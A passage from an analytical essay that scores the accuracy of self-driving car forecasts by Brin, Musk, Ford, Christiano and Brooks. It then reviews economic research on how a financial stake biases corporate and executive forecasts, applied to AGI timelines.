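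We can now work out a stretch factor for each event that Sergey Brin might have meant in his 2012 forecast. The hardest event to put a date on is a public service in ten cities. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on February 24, 2026. That brought the company to ten metropolitan areas, but riders in the new four needed an invitation. Anyone in Dallas could hail a car from August 4, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short posts. Waymo dropped the invitations in Houston on August 20 and in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on October 14. With Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, that makes ten cities open to everyone.

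| Forecast | Event counted | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Slip | Stretch factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brin, September 2012 | First cars on public roads with no safety driver, October 2017 | 5 years | 5.1 years | 0.1 years | 1.0 |
| The same | Public driverless service in one city, October 2020 | 5 years | 8.0 years | 3.0 years | 1.6 |
| The same | Public driverless service in ten cities, October 2026 | 5 years | 14.1 years | 9.1 years | 2.8 |
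| Cruise, November 2017 | Cruise's first driverless rides for the public, early 2022 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 |
| Musk, April 2019 | First driverless Tesla taxi, January 2026 | 1.7 years | 6.8 years | 5.1 years | 4.0 |
| Musk, January 2025 | The same | 5 months | 12 months | 7 months | 2.4 |

The stretch factor for Brin's single remark ranges from 1.0 to 2.8, depending on which event it is scored against. Google and Cruise get 1.6 and 2.0 when scored on roughly the same event, their own first public service. Changing the event therefore moved the score much more than changing the company did. The speaker also matters, at least at the extreme, since Musk's factor is 4.0. But someone who picks the event after seeing the results can usually make the industry look honest or dishonest. Comparisons between speakers are fair only when everyone is scored on the same event.

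Musk's two forecasts also show why both measures are useful. The forecast he made in January 2025 missed by only seven months, an ordinary delay for an engineering project, but its stretch factor is worse than Cruise's because he was looking just five months ahead. The slip is the more sensible measure for a forecast of a few months.

### Forecasts that haven't come true yet

We can't calculate the slip in Ford's forecast, because the car doesn't exist. Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning we know the error is larger than some amount but not how much larger. By December 2026, 10.3 years had passed since Ford's announcement. Ford had allowed 5.4, so the stretch factor is at least 1.9. BMW's promise of a fully autonomous car by 2021, made a few weeks before Ford's, is also unfulfilled, and its stretch factor is also at least 1.9.

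Among five companies' forecasts about their own products, the stretch factor is 1.6 for Google's, 2.0 for Cruise's and 4.0 for Tesla's from 2019, while Ford's and BMW's have no result yet. If we leave out Ford and BMW, the median is 2.0. If we enter them at today's value of 1.9, the median falls to 1.9, and the forecasts for two cars that have not arrived rank as more accurate than Cruise's forecast for a taxi that has carried passengers. If neither car ever arrives, both forecasts belong above Tesla's, and the median is 4.0. The two easy ways of handling censored forecasts therefore give a median error about half as large as it may turn out to be.

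Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they handle it with standard methods called survival analysis. These methods usually assume that the unfinished cases are otherwise like the finished ones, which is a poor assumption for car companies. Ford's wait, for example, is unfinished because its supplier shut down, which is a sign that the forecast was bad.

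Censoring can also make forecasters look worse than they were. Forecasts with early dates can be checked first, so a tally made in 2020 of forecasts whose dates had passed would have included only people who expected driverless cars by 2020. A fair tally has to include everyone who made a forecast in a given year, even those whose dates are still to come.

### Loud speakers and bold quotations

Nobody has a list of everyone who made a forecast, so people collect the forecasts they can find. Which ones they find depends on who talks most and whom journalists quote.

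Musk's many predictions over the years would outweigh the single forecasts from Ford, BMW and Nissan in a pooled sample, so it is best to count each speaker once per event. His full series is still useful for calculating a drift rate, which requires repeated predictions from the same person on the same question.

Press coverage also distorts the apparent error. If 100 engineers give expected dates spread evenly from 2020 to 2040, and the event happens in 2030, they are unbiased as a group. But if journalists quote the 20 engineers with the earliest dates, the quoted forecasts average 2022, and readers will conclude that engineers are eight years too optimistic.

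Rodney Brooks, a roboticist formerly at MIT, has for years shown audiences a slide of 20 forecasts by car and technology executives, taken from a web page as it stood in March 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had come due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true. The slide is good evidence that confident executives were wrong, but much weaker evidence about the typical executive.

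### What the industry told McKinsey

A survey largely avoids this problem, because everyone answers the same questions whether or not their answers would make a good headline. The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed the industry three times. In 2021, 75 executives at car, transport and software companies expected robotaxis at scale in 2026 or later, according to *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reported that the dates respondents gave in the summer of 2023 were two to three years later on average. *Where to next?*, based on a January 2025 survey of 91 people, reported that most dates had slipped by another one to two years.

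Between the first two surveys, the forecast dates moved back at least as fast as time passed, at a drift rate of 1 to 1.5. Over the next interval, the rate fell to between 0.5 and a little over 1.

A drift rate below 1 lets us estimate how long the wait will really be. Let R be the remaining wait according to today's forecast, and let d be the drift rate. When R years have passed, the forecast date has arrived, but in the meantime the forecasters have moved it back by d × R years. While those years pass they move it back again, by d × d × R, and so on. The total wait is

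R + dR + d²R + d³R + … = R ÷ (1 − d)

So if the drift rate d stays constant, the remaining wait will be 1 ÷ (1 − d) times as long as forecast, and that multiple is the forecast's stretch factor. A drift rate of 0.2 makes the wait 1.25 times as long, 0.5 doubles it, and 0.8 makes it five times as long. If the drift rate stays at 1 or above, the event never arrives.

McKinsey put the large-scale global rollout of robotaxis in 2030, up from 2029 in the previous survey two years earlier. That is a drift rate of 0.5, so the five years that remained in January 2025 become ten, and robotaxis arrive at scale in about 2035. The date for self-driving trucks moved from 2031 to 2032, so their seven remaining years become fourteen. The date for private cars that can drive themselves around cities moved from 2030 to 2032, which is a drift rate of 1, so the formula gives no date.

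These results are fragile, because the two surveys can support 2030, 2035 or 2040, depending on which McKinsey article we believe and how precisely we measure the time between the surveys. McKinsey wrote in its article on the 2023 survey that robotaxis at scale would come "by 2030". If that was the respondents' answer, the date hasn't moved from 2030. The surveys were also only about a year and a half apart, and dividing one year by 1.5 gives a drift rate of 0.67, which triples the wait and puts the date in 2040.

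The formula becomes useless as the drift rate gets close to 1. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in December 2026 he forecast it everywhere on Earth for 2027. If we treat those as the same event, he moved the date ten years in eleven, and the formula multiplies his remaining year by 11. If he had moved it ten and a half years, the multiplier would be 22. Above a drift rate of about 0.8, we can conclude only that the stated date is no guide to when the event will happen.

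A constant drift rate also assumes that unexpected difficulties will keep turning up as fast as they did before. This is reasonable when the same kind of work lies ahead, but it probably fails once a product is in use, because the people running it can then plan from actual costs and breakdowns. There is a hint of this in the third survey, where the estimated cost of developing self-driving trucks had risen by 50% to 60% since 2023 but the estimate for robotaxis had barely changed. McKinsey suggested that this was because companies were already expanding robotaxi services and knew better what they involved. A serious crash or a shortage of investors can also move the dates faster than any past trend.

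Most respondents to these surveys have a stake in the technology. The 2025 group included vice presidents of engineering and heads of strategy, although a few respondents came from universities, according to Movemnt's *Latest McKinsey report concludes autonomous technology is developing rapidly*. An answer that McKinsey will average with 90 others can't do much to raise a company's share price, so these people had less reason to exaggerate than an executive speaking in public. But they had careers invested in the technology, and the dates they forecast still kept moving later.

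Respondents to the 2021 survey expected the first private cars that could drive themselves on highways by 2024 or 2025, and those at start-ups gave earlier dates than those at established companies. Start-ups depend more on persuading investors, so a financial stake would produce this pattern. But optimists are also more likely to join start-ups, which would produce the same pattern. No such car was on sale by the end of 2025, so even the respondents at established companies were too early.

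### Forecasters with less at stake

Surprisingly few outsiders made forecasts of the same events that are good enough to compare with the companies'.

#### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano (2023), an AI safety researcher, described a set of bets he had just lost. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he then made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He had spent 10 to 20 hours researching the subject and had no obvious stake in it apart from the bets.

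By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly met the standard. One reader objected that Cruise was operating, or about to operate, in several more cities, and another counted eight cities altogether, which was still fewer than ten. Others replied that a service with a long waiting list, or one that covered half of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., was hardly available to the public.

Christiano later decided that 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. This seems right. The event came two and a half to three years after the seven-year deadline, so it wasn't unreasonable to think it might happen in time.

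Most of Christiano's contacts in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and the three who actually worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. At about the same time, Ford, BMW and Lyft were naming 2021. Three people is a tiny sample, but if they were typical, people inside the industry were more pessimistic in private than Christiano, a well-informed outsider, and the stake distorted what companies announced much more than what their engineers believed.

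Christiano blamed the industry's reputation for wild optimism on vague headlines, Musk, and high valuations. Valuations are poor evidence of what investors expected. An investor who sees a 10% chance that a company will be worth $20 billion can reasonably value it at $2 billion while thinking it will probably fail.

In July 2023 a reader asked Christiano for a new forecast. He gave a median of 2.5 years until members of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities, or 3.5 years if the service had to cover most commutes in each city. The first median pointed to about January 2026. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area on February 24, 2026, and the Associated Press (2026) also counted ten that day, up from six. By this count, his forecast was about a month early.

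A strict scorer would count his forecast as fulfilled later, because Orlando isn't one of the 50 largest cities and service in the four new cities began by invitation. By September 2, Waymo had started admitting riders in Denver and San Diego, both well inside the top 50, for a total of 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By October 14, anyone could hail a Waymo in ten cities, though one of them, Tampa, is on the edge of the top 50. The actual wait was therefore between 2.6 and 3.2 years, and the stretch factor between 1.0 and 1.3. That is an excellent forecast, especially since he had just lost a dozen bets on the same subject.

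It also shows that adjusting for past drift can make a forecast worse. Christiano's median in 2016 can't have been later than July 2023, since he gave a 60% chance of success by then. Seven years later, his median was January 2026. It had moved by at least 2.5 years in 7.3 years, a drift rate of at least 0.34. The formula would have stretched his 2.5 remaining years to at least 3.8 and put the tenth city no earlier than the spring of 2027. The tenth city came sooner than that on every reading. Christiano had already learned from his mistake, so adjusting his new forecast for it would have overcorrected.

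#### Brooks's scorecards

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with a promise to score them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most of those about cars take the form "no earlier than" some year. Some of the important ones were:

- A driverless taxi service in ten major US cities: no earlier than 2025.
- The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028.
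- A driverless taxi in one major city that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like: no earlier than 2032.

A prediction of "no earlier than 2025" is wrong only if the event happens before 2025, so it is still correct if the event never happens. The year is the earliest Brooks thought possible, not his best guess, so we can't fairly compare his success rate with that of executives who named the year in which something would happen.

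Still, he predicted the spread of the service well. If we ignore his further condition that the cars also be usable with drivers at other times, the service reached its tenth city in 2026, about a year after his earliest date. His prediction for 50 cities looks likely to hold, as Waymo was in 14 in September 2026.

Brooks did badly on the third. He took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025 and accepted that the service there looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. It had arrived eight years ahead of his date. But he didn't mark his prediction wrong, because Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they get stuck. He invented a category for such cases, "hemming and hawing".

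Brooks (2020) had applied a similar standard earlier, when he refused to count Waymo's first driverless rides in Chandler, Arizona. He objected that Chandler was only the 84th largest US city, that just a few hundred pre-approved people could ride at first, that a remote employee monitored every trip, and that the taxis stopped when it rained. Most of those objections were fair at the time.

Readers disputed the San Francisco decision in calvinfo's *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. One accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles between disengagements in California in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, that remote advice doesn't count as one, and that companies keep its frequency secret. Cruise's cars had reportedly needed human help about every five miles. The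 first reader then agreed that a car that needs help that often isn't really driving itself, but doubted that Waymo's cars needed it nearly as often.

Brooks has a point about cost, because a company that needs many remote workers still has a labor bill. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. But passengers in San Francisco can ride in a car with nobody at the wheel, which is what most people who read the prediction in 2018 would have taken it to mean. It is therefore fairer to score the prediction as too pessimistic by about eight years.

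Brooks is not completely disinterested either. He is well known for deflating technological hype, so his reputation gives him some reason to want driverless cars to be late, and he marks his own predictions. His business gave him no obvious reason to want this. Rethink Robotics, a company he founded, delivered thousands of robots to factories between 2012 and 2018, and enthusiasm for robots may even have helped it.

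#### Other outsiders

Academic opinion was less cautious than these two cases suggest. The Stanford panel on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' list expected self-driving by 2020, in the middle of the carmakers' range. By contrast, the transport analyst Todd Litman has long argued that most of the benefits of driverless cars won't arrive until the 2040s or later, a forecast nobody can score yet. The World Economic Forum (2025) concluded in a white paper that predictions about deployment had tended to be too optimistic, without singling out those from companies.

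### How much of the error the stake explains

Stake bias is the interested parties' error minus the outsiders' error on the same event. Written out in slips, this is

stake bias = (actual date − companies' date) − (actual date − outsiders' date) = outsiders' date − companies' date

To estimate stake bias in years, we only need to know how much earlier the companies' dates were than those of forecasters without a stake. The actual date cancels out when we subtract one group's error from the other's, so we don't have to settle whether the tenth city counted in February or October 2026, or even wait for the event. We do need the actual date to measure the common error, the part that everybody shared.

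A self-driving ride service open to the public in ten US cities is the best event for comparing the car forecasts. The companies didn't forecast exactly this, but their forecasts of a high-volume self-driving car for ride-sharing, or of self-driving cars providing most of Lyft's rides, imply at least as much. The table treats each company's date as a forecast for the whole industry, which is generous to companies that never delivered anything.

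| Forecaster | Made | Date given | Slip | Stretch factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen, Baidu, Delphi and Mobileye | 2016 | End of 2019 | 6.2 to 6.8 years | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| Ford, BMW, Lyft | 2016 | End of 2021 | 4.2 to 4.8 years | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Christiano | April 2016 | July 2023 or a little earlier | At least 2.6 years | At least 1.4 |
| Brooks | January 2018 | 2025 or later | At most 1.8 years | At most 1.3 |

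The smallest gap is about a year and a half, between Ford's group and Christiano, and the largest is five years, between Volkswagen's group and Brooks. Stake bias therefore accounts for somewhere between 1.5 and 5 years of a total error of roughly 4 to 7 years, or from a third to four-fifths of it. The companies' stretch factors were between 1.3 and a little over 2 times as large as the outsiders'. A reasonable single guess is that the stake made these dates two or three years too early, for forecasts that looked about three to five years ahead.

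Even this range may be too narrow. If the Stanford panel is the right comparison, the outsiders' date was 2020, no later than Ford's, and the stake explains none of the error. The panel probably deserves less weight than Christiano because it didn't define its event as ten cities, but without it the answer depends on two individuals. We remember their forecasts partly because they wrote them down and came back to them. The comparison leaves out outsiders who made foolish predictions about cars in 2016 and then forgot them, which makes outsiders look better and the stake look more important.

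The company forecasts are selected in the opposite direction, because they are the ones bold enough for somebody to have recorded. Some, like Ford's, were also goals, whereas Christiano gave a probability. Part of the gap between Ford and Christiano is therefore the difference between a target and a median, although a listener who mistakes the target for a forecast will be misled by the same number of years. Brooks spoke almost two years after the companies did, and Christiano had become less optimistic by then, so some of the gap between Brooks and Volkswagen reflects better evidence.

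Two further problems would remain even with a perfect sample. First, the calculation counts as stake bias any enthusiasm that insiders would have felt without a financial stake. Second, outsiders got much of their information from company announcements and demonstrations. If Ford's publicity led an academic to say 2020 instead of 2025, the stake caused that error too, but the calculation counts it as common error because insiders and outsiders both made it. These problems push the estimate of stake bias in opposite directions, and nobody has measured the size of either for cars.

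## What research on corporate guidance says about bias

The car forecasts suggest that a financial stake made predicted dates two or three years too early, but there are too few to show how it did so. Researchers have far more data on guidance, a company's public forecasts of its own results or products. Many listed companies forecast their profits every year, and audited results follow within months, so researchers can test whether forecasts get worse when the forecaster has more to gain.

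### Four routes from a stake to an early date

Suppose the head of an AI company says in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2029, and it arrives in 2034. Their financial stake could have contributed to this error in any of four ways.

| Route | What happens | Evidence that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate exaggeration | The speaker expects 2034 and says 2029 | Later dates in private plans; public dates that get earlier just before a share sale |
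| Sincere optimism | The speaker wants 2029 to be right and comes to believe it | The same date in private, and spending to match; overconfidence even on subjects where the speaker has nothing to gain |
| Selection of optimists | People who already expected 2029 found or join the company, and people who expected 2040 work elsewhere | Dates that the same people gave before they joined |
| A goal reported as a forecast | The company aims for 2029 and expects to be late, but the audience hears a prediction | An internal plan with both a target and an expected date; the full quotation |

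Selection can fill AI companies with people who expect AGI soon, without anybody changing their mind. An engineer who expects AGI in 2029 will value shares in an AI company more than one who expects it in 2040, and will accept a lower salary to get them.

Each source of bias needs a different remedy. Taking away the speaker's shares would remove a motive to exaggerate, but it wouldn't change the mind of someone who expected AGI by 2029 before joining the company. Asking for the probability of AGI by 2029, instead of a date, would show whether the date was a goal, but it wouldn't reveal a sincere mistake. Three people in the car industry told Christiano that even odds of self-driving cars by 2023 seemed crazy. Their reaction is weak evidence for exaggeration or misreported goals, because selection would have made them optimists.

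### What a biased speaker can still convey

In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of communication in which a speaker faces no penalty for saying something false. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, applies the model's standard example to managers' profit forecasts, where the law imposes little penalty for a mistake that looks honest.

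The speaker knows a number m. The listener knows only that m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then chooses an action y. Their losses are

listener's loss = (y − m)²

speaker's loss = (y − m − b)²

The listener wants y to equal m, and the speaker wants y to equal m + b, where b is the speaker's bias. Both know b.

With a bias of 0.1, the listener can't rely on exact reports. If the listener believed every report, the speaker would add 0.1 to each one. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would then add 0.2, and the escalation would continue because there is no penalty for exaggerating.

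A cruder message can still work. Suppose the speaker says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at some number a. The listener's best response is the middle of the range: a/2 after "low" and (1 + a)/2 after "high". A speaker whose m is exactly at the boundary must have no reason to prefer either message, so the action this speaker wants, a + b, has to be halfway between the two responses:

a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

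With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the listener chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from those two choices. The speaker can't divide the range more finely, because three meaningful messages would require a bias below 1/12. At a bias of 0.25, the boundary reaches 0, every speaker says "high", and the listener learns nothing.

Applied to timelines, the number measures how near AGI is, from 0 (20 years away) to 1 (now). A bias of 0.1 means the speaker wants people to expect AGI two years sooner than the speaker does. The two messages are then "soon", meaning within 14 years, and "not soon", meaning 14 to 20 years away. A listener should expect AGI in about 7 years after hearing "soon" and in about 17 after hearing "not soon". A company head who says "three years" conveys no more than "soon", because one who privately expected ten years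 would say the same. If the speaker wants to shift expectations by five years or more, the listener should ignore the date.

In this model, bias makes the message less precise but doesn't mislead the listener on average, because the listener allows for it. With a bias of 0.1, hearing the message still cuts the listener's average squared error by 63%, from 0.083 with no message to 0.031.

"Not soon" is also the more informative message, since it narrows the range to 6 years instead of 14. This might be expected because, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*, a speaker who is known to lean upwards can credibly "confess" to the lowest value. According to Jiang, John Morgan and Phillip Stocken similarly concluded that when investors aren't sure whether a stock analyst shares their interests, the analyst can credibly deliver bad news but not good news.

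In the formula, b is how far the speaker wants to move the listener, so we can't substitute the two or three years from the car forecasts, which are an error in the stated dates. The model also assumes that the speaker doesn't want people to become far too excited. Wolitzky shows that a speaker who always wants people to expect the earliest possible date can't convey anything about the date. The heads of AI companies are probably between these two cases. They want investors to be excited, but investors who expect AGI next year will be angry if it hasn't arrived by the year after.

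A speaker who only wants to make a sale can sometimes give useful comparisons. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and a customer will buy at most one. The seller can honestly say which is better, because either answer raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, we might believe a company head about whether AI will master software engineering before laboratory work, even if we ignore the dates they give for both, as long as both answers would bring in about the same amount of money.

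Talk usually has some consequences for the speaker, so recent theoretical work models speakers who can also give a number that they lose something by inflating. A vague label combined with such a number conveys more than either does alone when the speaker's bias is moderate, but talk without the number does better than the combination when the bias is small.

### Managers' forecasts of their own profits

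Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2005, tested whether managers bias their forecasts more when the bias is harder to detect. They took each company's first forecast of annual profit per share for a given year, which produced 955 forecasts from 600 companies between 1996 and 2000. Managers made these forecasts, on average, about six months before the company's financial year ended. A manager who exaggerated can blame bad luck when profits are unpredictable, so the researchers measured how hard a forecast was to check by combining five signs of unpredictable profits, including disagreement among outside analysts and the width of the manager's own forecast range.

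Managers of companies in financial trouble have a reason to sound hopeful, since investors may otherwise replace them. When profits were hard to predict, these managers gave more optimistic forecasts than managers of healthy companies did. The estimated effect was about nine times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Companies in industries with only a few large firms have a reason to sound gloomy, because high profits attract new competitors. When profits were hard to predict, these companies gave more pessimistic forecasts than other companies did, and the estimated effect was 3.3 times its standard error.

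These results fit deliberate exaggeration better than selection, since it isn't obvious why companies in concentrated industries would attract pessimists. They don't rule out sincere bias, because unpredictable profits also make wishful thinking easier.

The average forecast was too high by about 1.5% of the share price when it was better than analysts expected, and by 1.8% when it was worse. On a $30 share, that is 45 and 54 cents. The difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, but investors allowed for the likely exaggeration in good news within days, while they at first took bad news at face value and corrected their mistake over the following weeks. So a forecast that disappoints people can still be too optimistic. If the head of an AI company moves a predicted date for AGI from 2028 to 2030, listeners may wrongly take 2030 at face value.

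Other research found little or no bias. Rogers and Stocken noted that forecasts from the late 1960s and early 1970s were too optimistic on average, but that several studies of later periods found no bias. They left out one obvious incentive, the need to raise money, because Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had found in 1995 that companies about to raise money gave unbiased forecasts. This is probably because investors who buy shares after a false forecast are likely to sue. An AI company's need for money therefore does not by itself show that its dates are too early. A company that needs money may forecast honestly if it expects to be punished for false forecasts.

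#### What makes a forecast credible

Investors can also discount forecasts too much. *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) illustrates this with a company that the market expects to earn 5 cents a share. Its managers correctly forecast 10 cents. If investors distrust them and raise their estimate only to 7 cents, the share price rises too little at first and catches up later.

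The researchers looked for this pattern in forecasts from 1996 to 2008. In the three months after the initial reaction, shares gained another 3.65% relative to comparable shares when the news was in the best fifth, and lost another 0.95% when it was in the worst fifth. This gap of 4.6 percentage points was about 3 points smaller when managers had a record of accurate forecasts, so investors had judged those managers more accurately and had been too skeptical of the rest.

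A good record may not deserve so much trust. Rogers and Stocken found that a manager's previous error didn't reliably predict the next one, though more than a third of their cases had no earlier forecast to compare with. The forecast horizon was a more reliable guide in their data, as forecasts made further ahead were more optimistic.

Precise forecasts also impress investors. In an experiment by Hirst, Koonce and Miller, investors' confidence in their own judgment of a company's profits depended on both the managers' record and the specificity of their forecast. A narrow range can reflect real knowledge, but a speaker who faces no penalty for being wrong can give one without it.

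Supporting detail seems to make a forecast more credible when other people can check it. Amy Hutton, Gregory Miller and Douglas Skinner found that bad-news forecasts always moved share prices, while good-news forecasts did so only when managers added statements that investors could verify later, such as a forecast of sales. General talk about the company's strengths didn't have this effect.

### Analysts who work for a bank

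Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' profits and recommend whether to buy their shares. Their employers often want business from the same companies. In 1998 Business Week reported that a brokerage firm earned about five cents a share on institutional investors' trades, and 15 to 20 times as much per share for handling a company's first sale of stock to the public.

Roni Michaely and Kent Womack studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had handled the offering did worse than shares recommended by analysts elsewhere, and investors didn't fully allow for the difference. The bank's analysts seem to have exaggerated to help a client, but some of the difference could also arise because a company may hire a bank whose analysts already admire it.

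Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar distinguished sincere optimism from strategy by comparing analysts' share recommendations with their profit forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both. But many analysts with a conflict of interest combined glowing recommendations with less optimistic profit forecasts, which sincere optimism can't easily explain. The recommendation encourages small investors to buy, and the low forecast gives the company's managers a target they can beat. The same test could work for AI companies, if we compared the dates their heads give on stage with the dates they put into contracts.

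#### Forecasts that start high and end low

A financial stake can even make forecasts too pessimistic. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001), in *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, examined 681,413 analysts' forecasts of annual profits from 1983 to 1998, grouped by how many months remained before the company announced its results. A year ahead, the share of companies whose forecasts were too high was 19 percentage points larger than the share whose forecasts were too low. In the last month, the share whose forecasts were too low was larger by 11 points, or by 22 points from 1995 to 1998.

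The early errors were much larger than the late ones. The median forecast made a year ahead was too high by 0.28% of the share price, or 8.4 cents on a $30 share. In the last month of the 1995–1998 period, it was too low by 1.5 cents. But companies get a disproportionate reward for narrowly beating the final forecast, and investors seem to forget that the earlier forecasts were higher.

Analysts made these forecasts, but managers could influence them with hints. The switch to pessimism appeared only after 1991, when managers were receiving many more stock options and regulators had begun letting them sell shares as soon as they exercised an option. It was strongest at companies that were about to issue shares or whose managers were about to sell their own. The timing alone is weak evidence because much else changed in the 1990s, but Richardson and colleagues found the same shift after accounting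 for companies' size, growth and profitability.

These managers wanted a high share price, and this pushed the last forecasts down. The direction of the bias depended on how soon the forecast would be checked. An AI company might similarly benefit from talking up AGI in 2030 while playing down the model it will release next month.

### Overconfidence with nothing to sell

Executives can be badly wrong even when exaggeration would gain them nothing. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey spent ten years asking senior finance executives to forecast the return on the S&P 500. Each executive gave a range meant to have an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but across more than 13,300 forecasts, the ranges contained it only 36% of the time.

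No executive could move the stock market by answering a survey, so exaggeration isn't a plausible explanation. The executives who were most overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies, which then invested and borrowed more. That suggests overconfidence is a personal trait, which promotion may select for.

A range can be too narrow without being too early. If the head of an AI company says AGI will come between 2028 and 2030, this research is a reason to widen the range at both ends, but shifting its middle requires other evidence.

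### Products that arrive late or never

Annual profit forecasts cover a few months of an existing business. Announcements of new products are more like AGI timelines, because both concern something that hasn't been built yet.

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 important software products that companies announced before release between 1985 and 1995. They found that 47% were more than three months late, and argued that some companies had announced early to discourage rivals. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 8,000 American software projects in 1995 and found that 84% failed to finish on time, on budget and with every feature. A project that finished on time but dropped one feature counts as a failure, so this figure is less useful than it looks. More than 30% of the projects were cancelled, which is a better parallel to Ford's car.

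"Vaporware" is critics' term for a product that a company announces but can't deliver. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, used a model to show that announcing vaporware can be a rational strategy when only the company knows whether it has a product to sell. A potential rival can't tell a bluff from a real announcement, so the bluff may keep the rival out of the market. A company worried about competitors may both understate its profits and overstate its progress, because high profits attract rivals and a nearly finished product discourages them.

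Such announcements still carry some information if the company cares about its reputation. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) modeled a company that loses nothing directly by exaggerating but wants people to believe its later announcements, and found that what it says can partly reveal the product's quality. Investors seem to look for signs of commitment. *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and would be hard to reverse, but didn't respond to easily reversible ones.

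Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal studied 101 companies that missed a product launch date, and found that announcing the delay reduced a company's market value by an average of 5.25%, or about $119 million. Investors must have put some faith in the original dates, or the announcements wouldn't have lowered the companies' value.

### Promoters of large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has made the best-known case that forecasters lie. With Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, he compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects, including railways, bridges and roads. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28%, and for rail 45%. In a later study of traffic, new rail lines carried on average about half the passengers their promoters had forecast.

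The researchers argued that honest errors would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and would shrink as planners gained experience. But the cost estimates were mostly too low and hadn't improved in 70 years. Promoters gain when a government approves their project, and the real cost usually emerges too late to stop it. The researchers concluded that deliberate misrepresentation best explained the pattern.

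Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out that selection could produce a similar pattern even if nobody lies. Suppose two proposed railways would each really cost $100 million, and an honest but imprecise estimator is equally likely to put each at $80 million or $120 million. These estimates are unbiased, but the government builds the railway that looks cheaper. At least one estimate will be $80 million three times in four, so the estimate for the chosen railway averages $90 million, which is $10 million less than it will cost.

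Investors choose between AI companies in much the same way. If several founders make honest but uncertain forecasts and investors give the most money to whoever predicts AGI soonest, the best-funded founder will probably be too optimistic. Confirming that every founder is sincere wouldn't remove this bias.

Flyvbjerg's evidence doesn't rule out lying either, and selection and lying probably both contribute. Selection is strongest when many proposals compete for one budget, and lying should leave traces in private documents. Cost overruns and passenger numbers also differ from delays, so the 28% can't be converted into a number of years.

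### What American law punishes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, used to bar companies from putting forecasts in their official filings. It changed its position in 1973, and in 1979 it gave managers some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 widened this protection, known as the safe harbor. Rogers and Stocken recalled that opponents called it a "license to lie".

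Under the Act, a listed company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast by showing that it identified the statement as a forecast and warned investors specifically about what might go wrong. It can also win if the investors fail to prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, treats these as separate defenses, so adequate warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker doubted.

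Tesla benefited from this safe harbor in 2021. Investors had sued over its 2017 statements about a goal of producing 5,000 cars a week, which it made after factory staff told Musk the goal was unreasonable. The court held that such aspirations can qualify for the safe harbor and that internal disagreement wasn't enough to remove that protection, according to law firm Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021).

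A separate rule protects vague boasts that judges call "puffery", meaning praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Davis Polk reported that the Ninth Circuit treated statements about the strength of the toy company Funko's inventory as puffery because they didn't concretely describe the past or present. By this standard, "our progress is incredible" is puffery. "A million robotaxis next year" is too specific to be puffery, but the safe harbor can protect it as a forecast.

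#### Lamontagne v. Tesla

The main American case about driverless forecasts began in 2023 as *Lamontagne v. Tesla*. Investors alleged that Tesla and Musk had misled them from 2019 to 2023 about the safety, capability and timing of Tesla's automated driving. A district judge dismissed the suit in September 2024. She found that most of the statements were covered by the safe harbor, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

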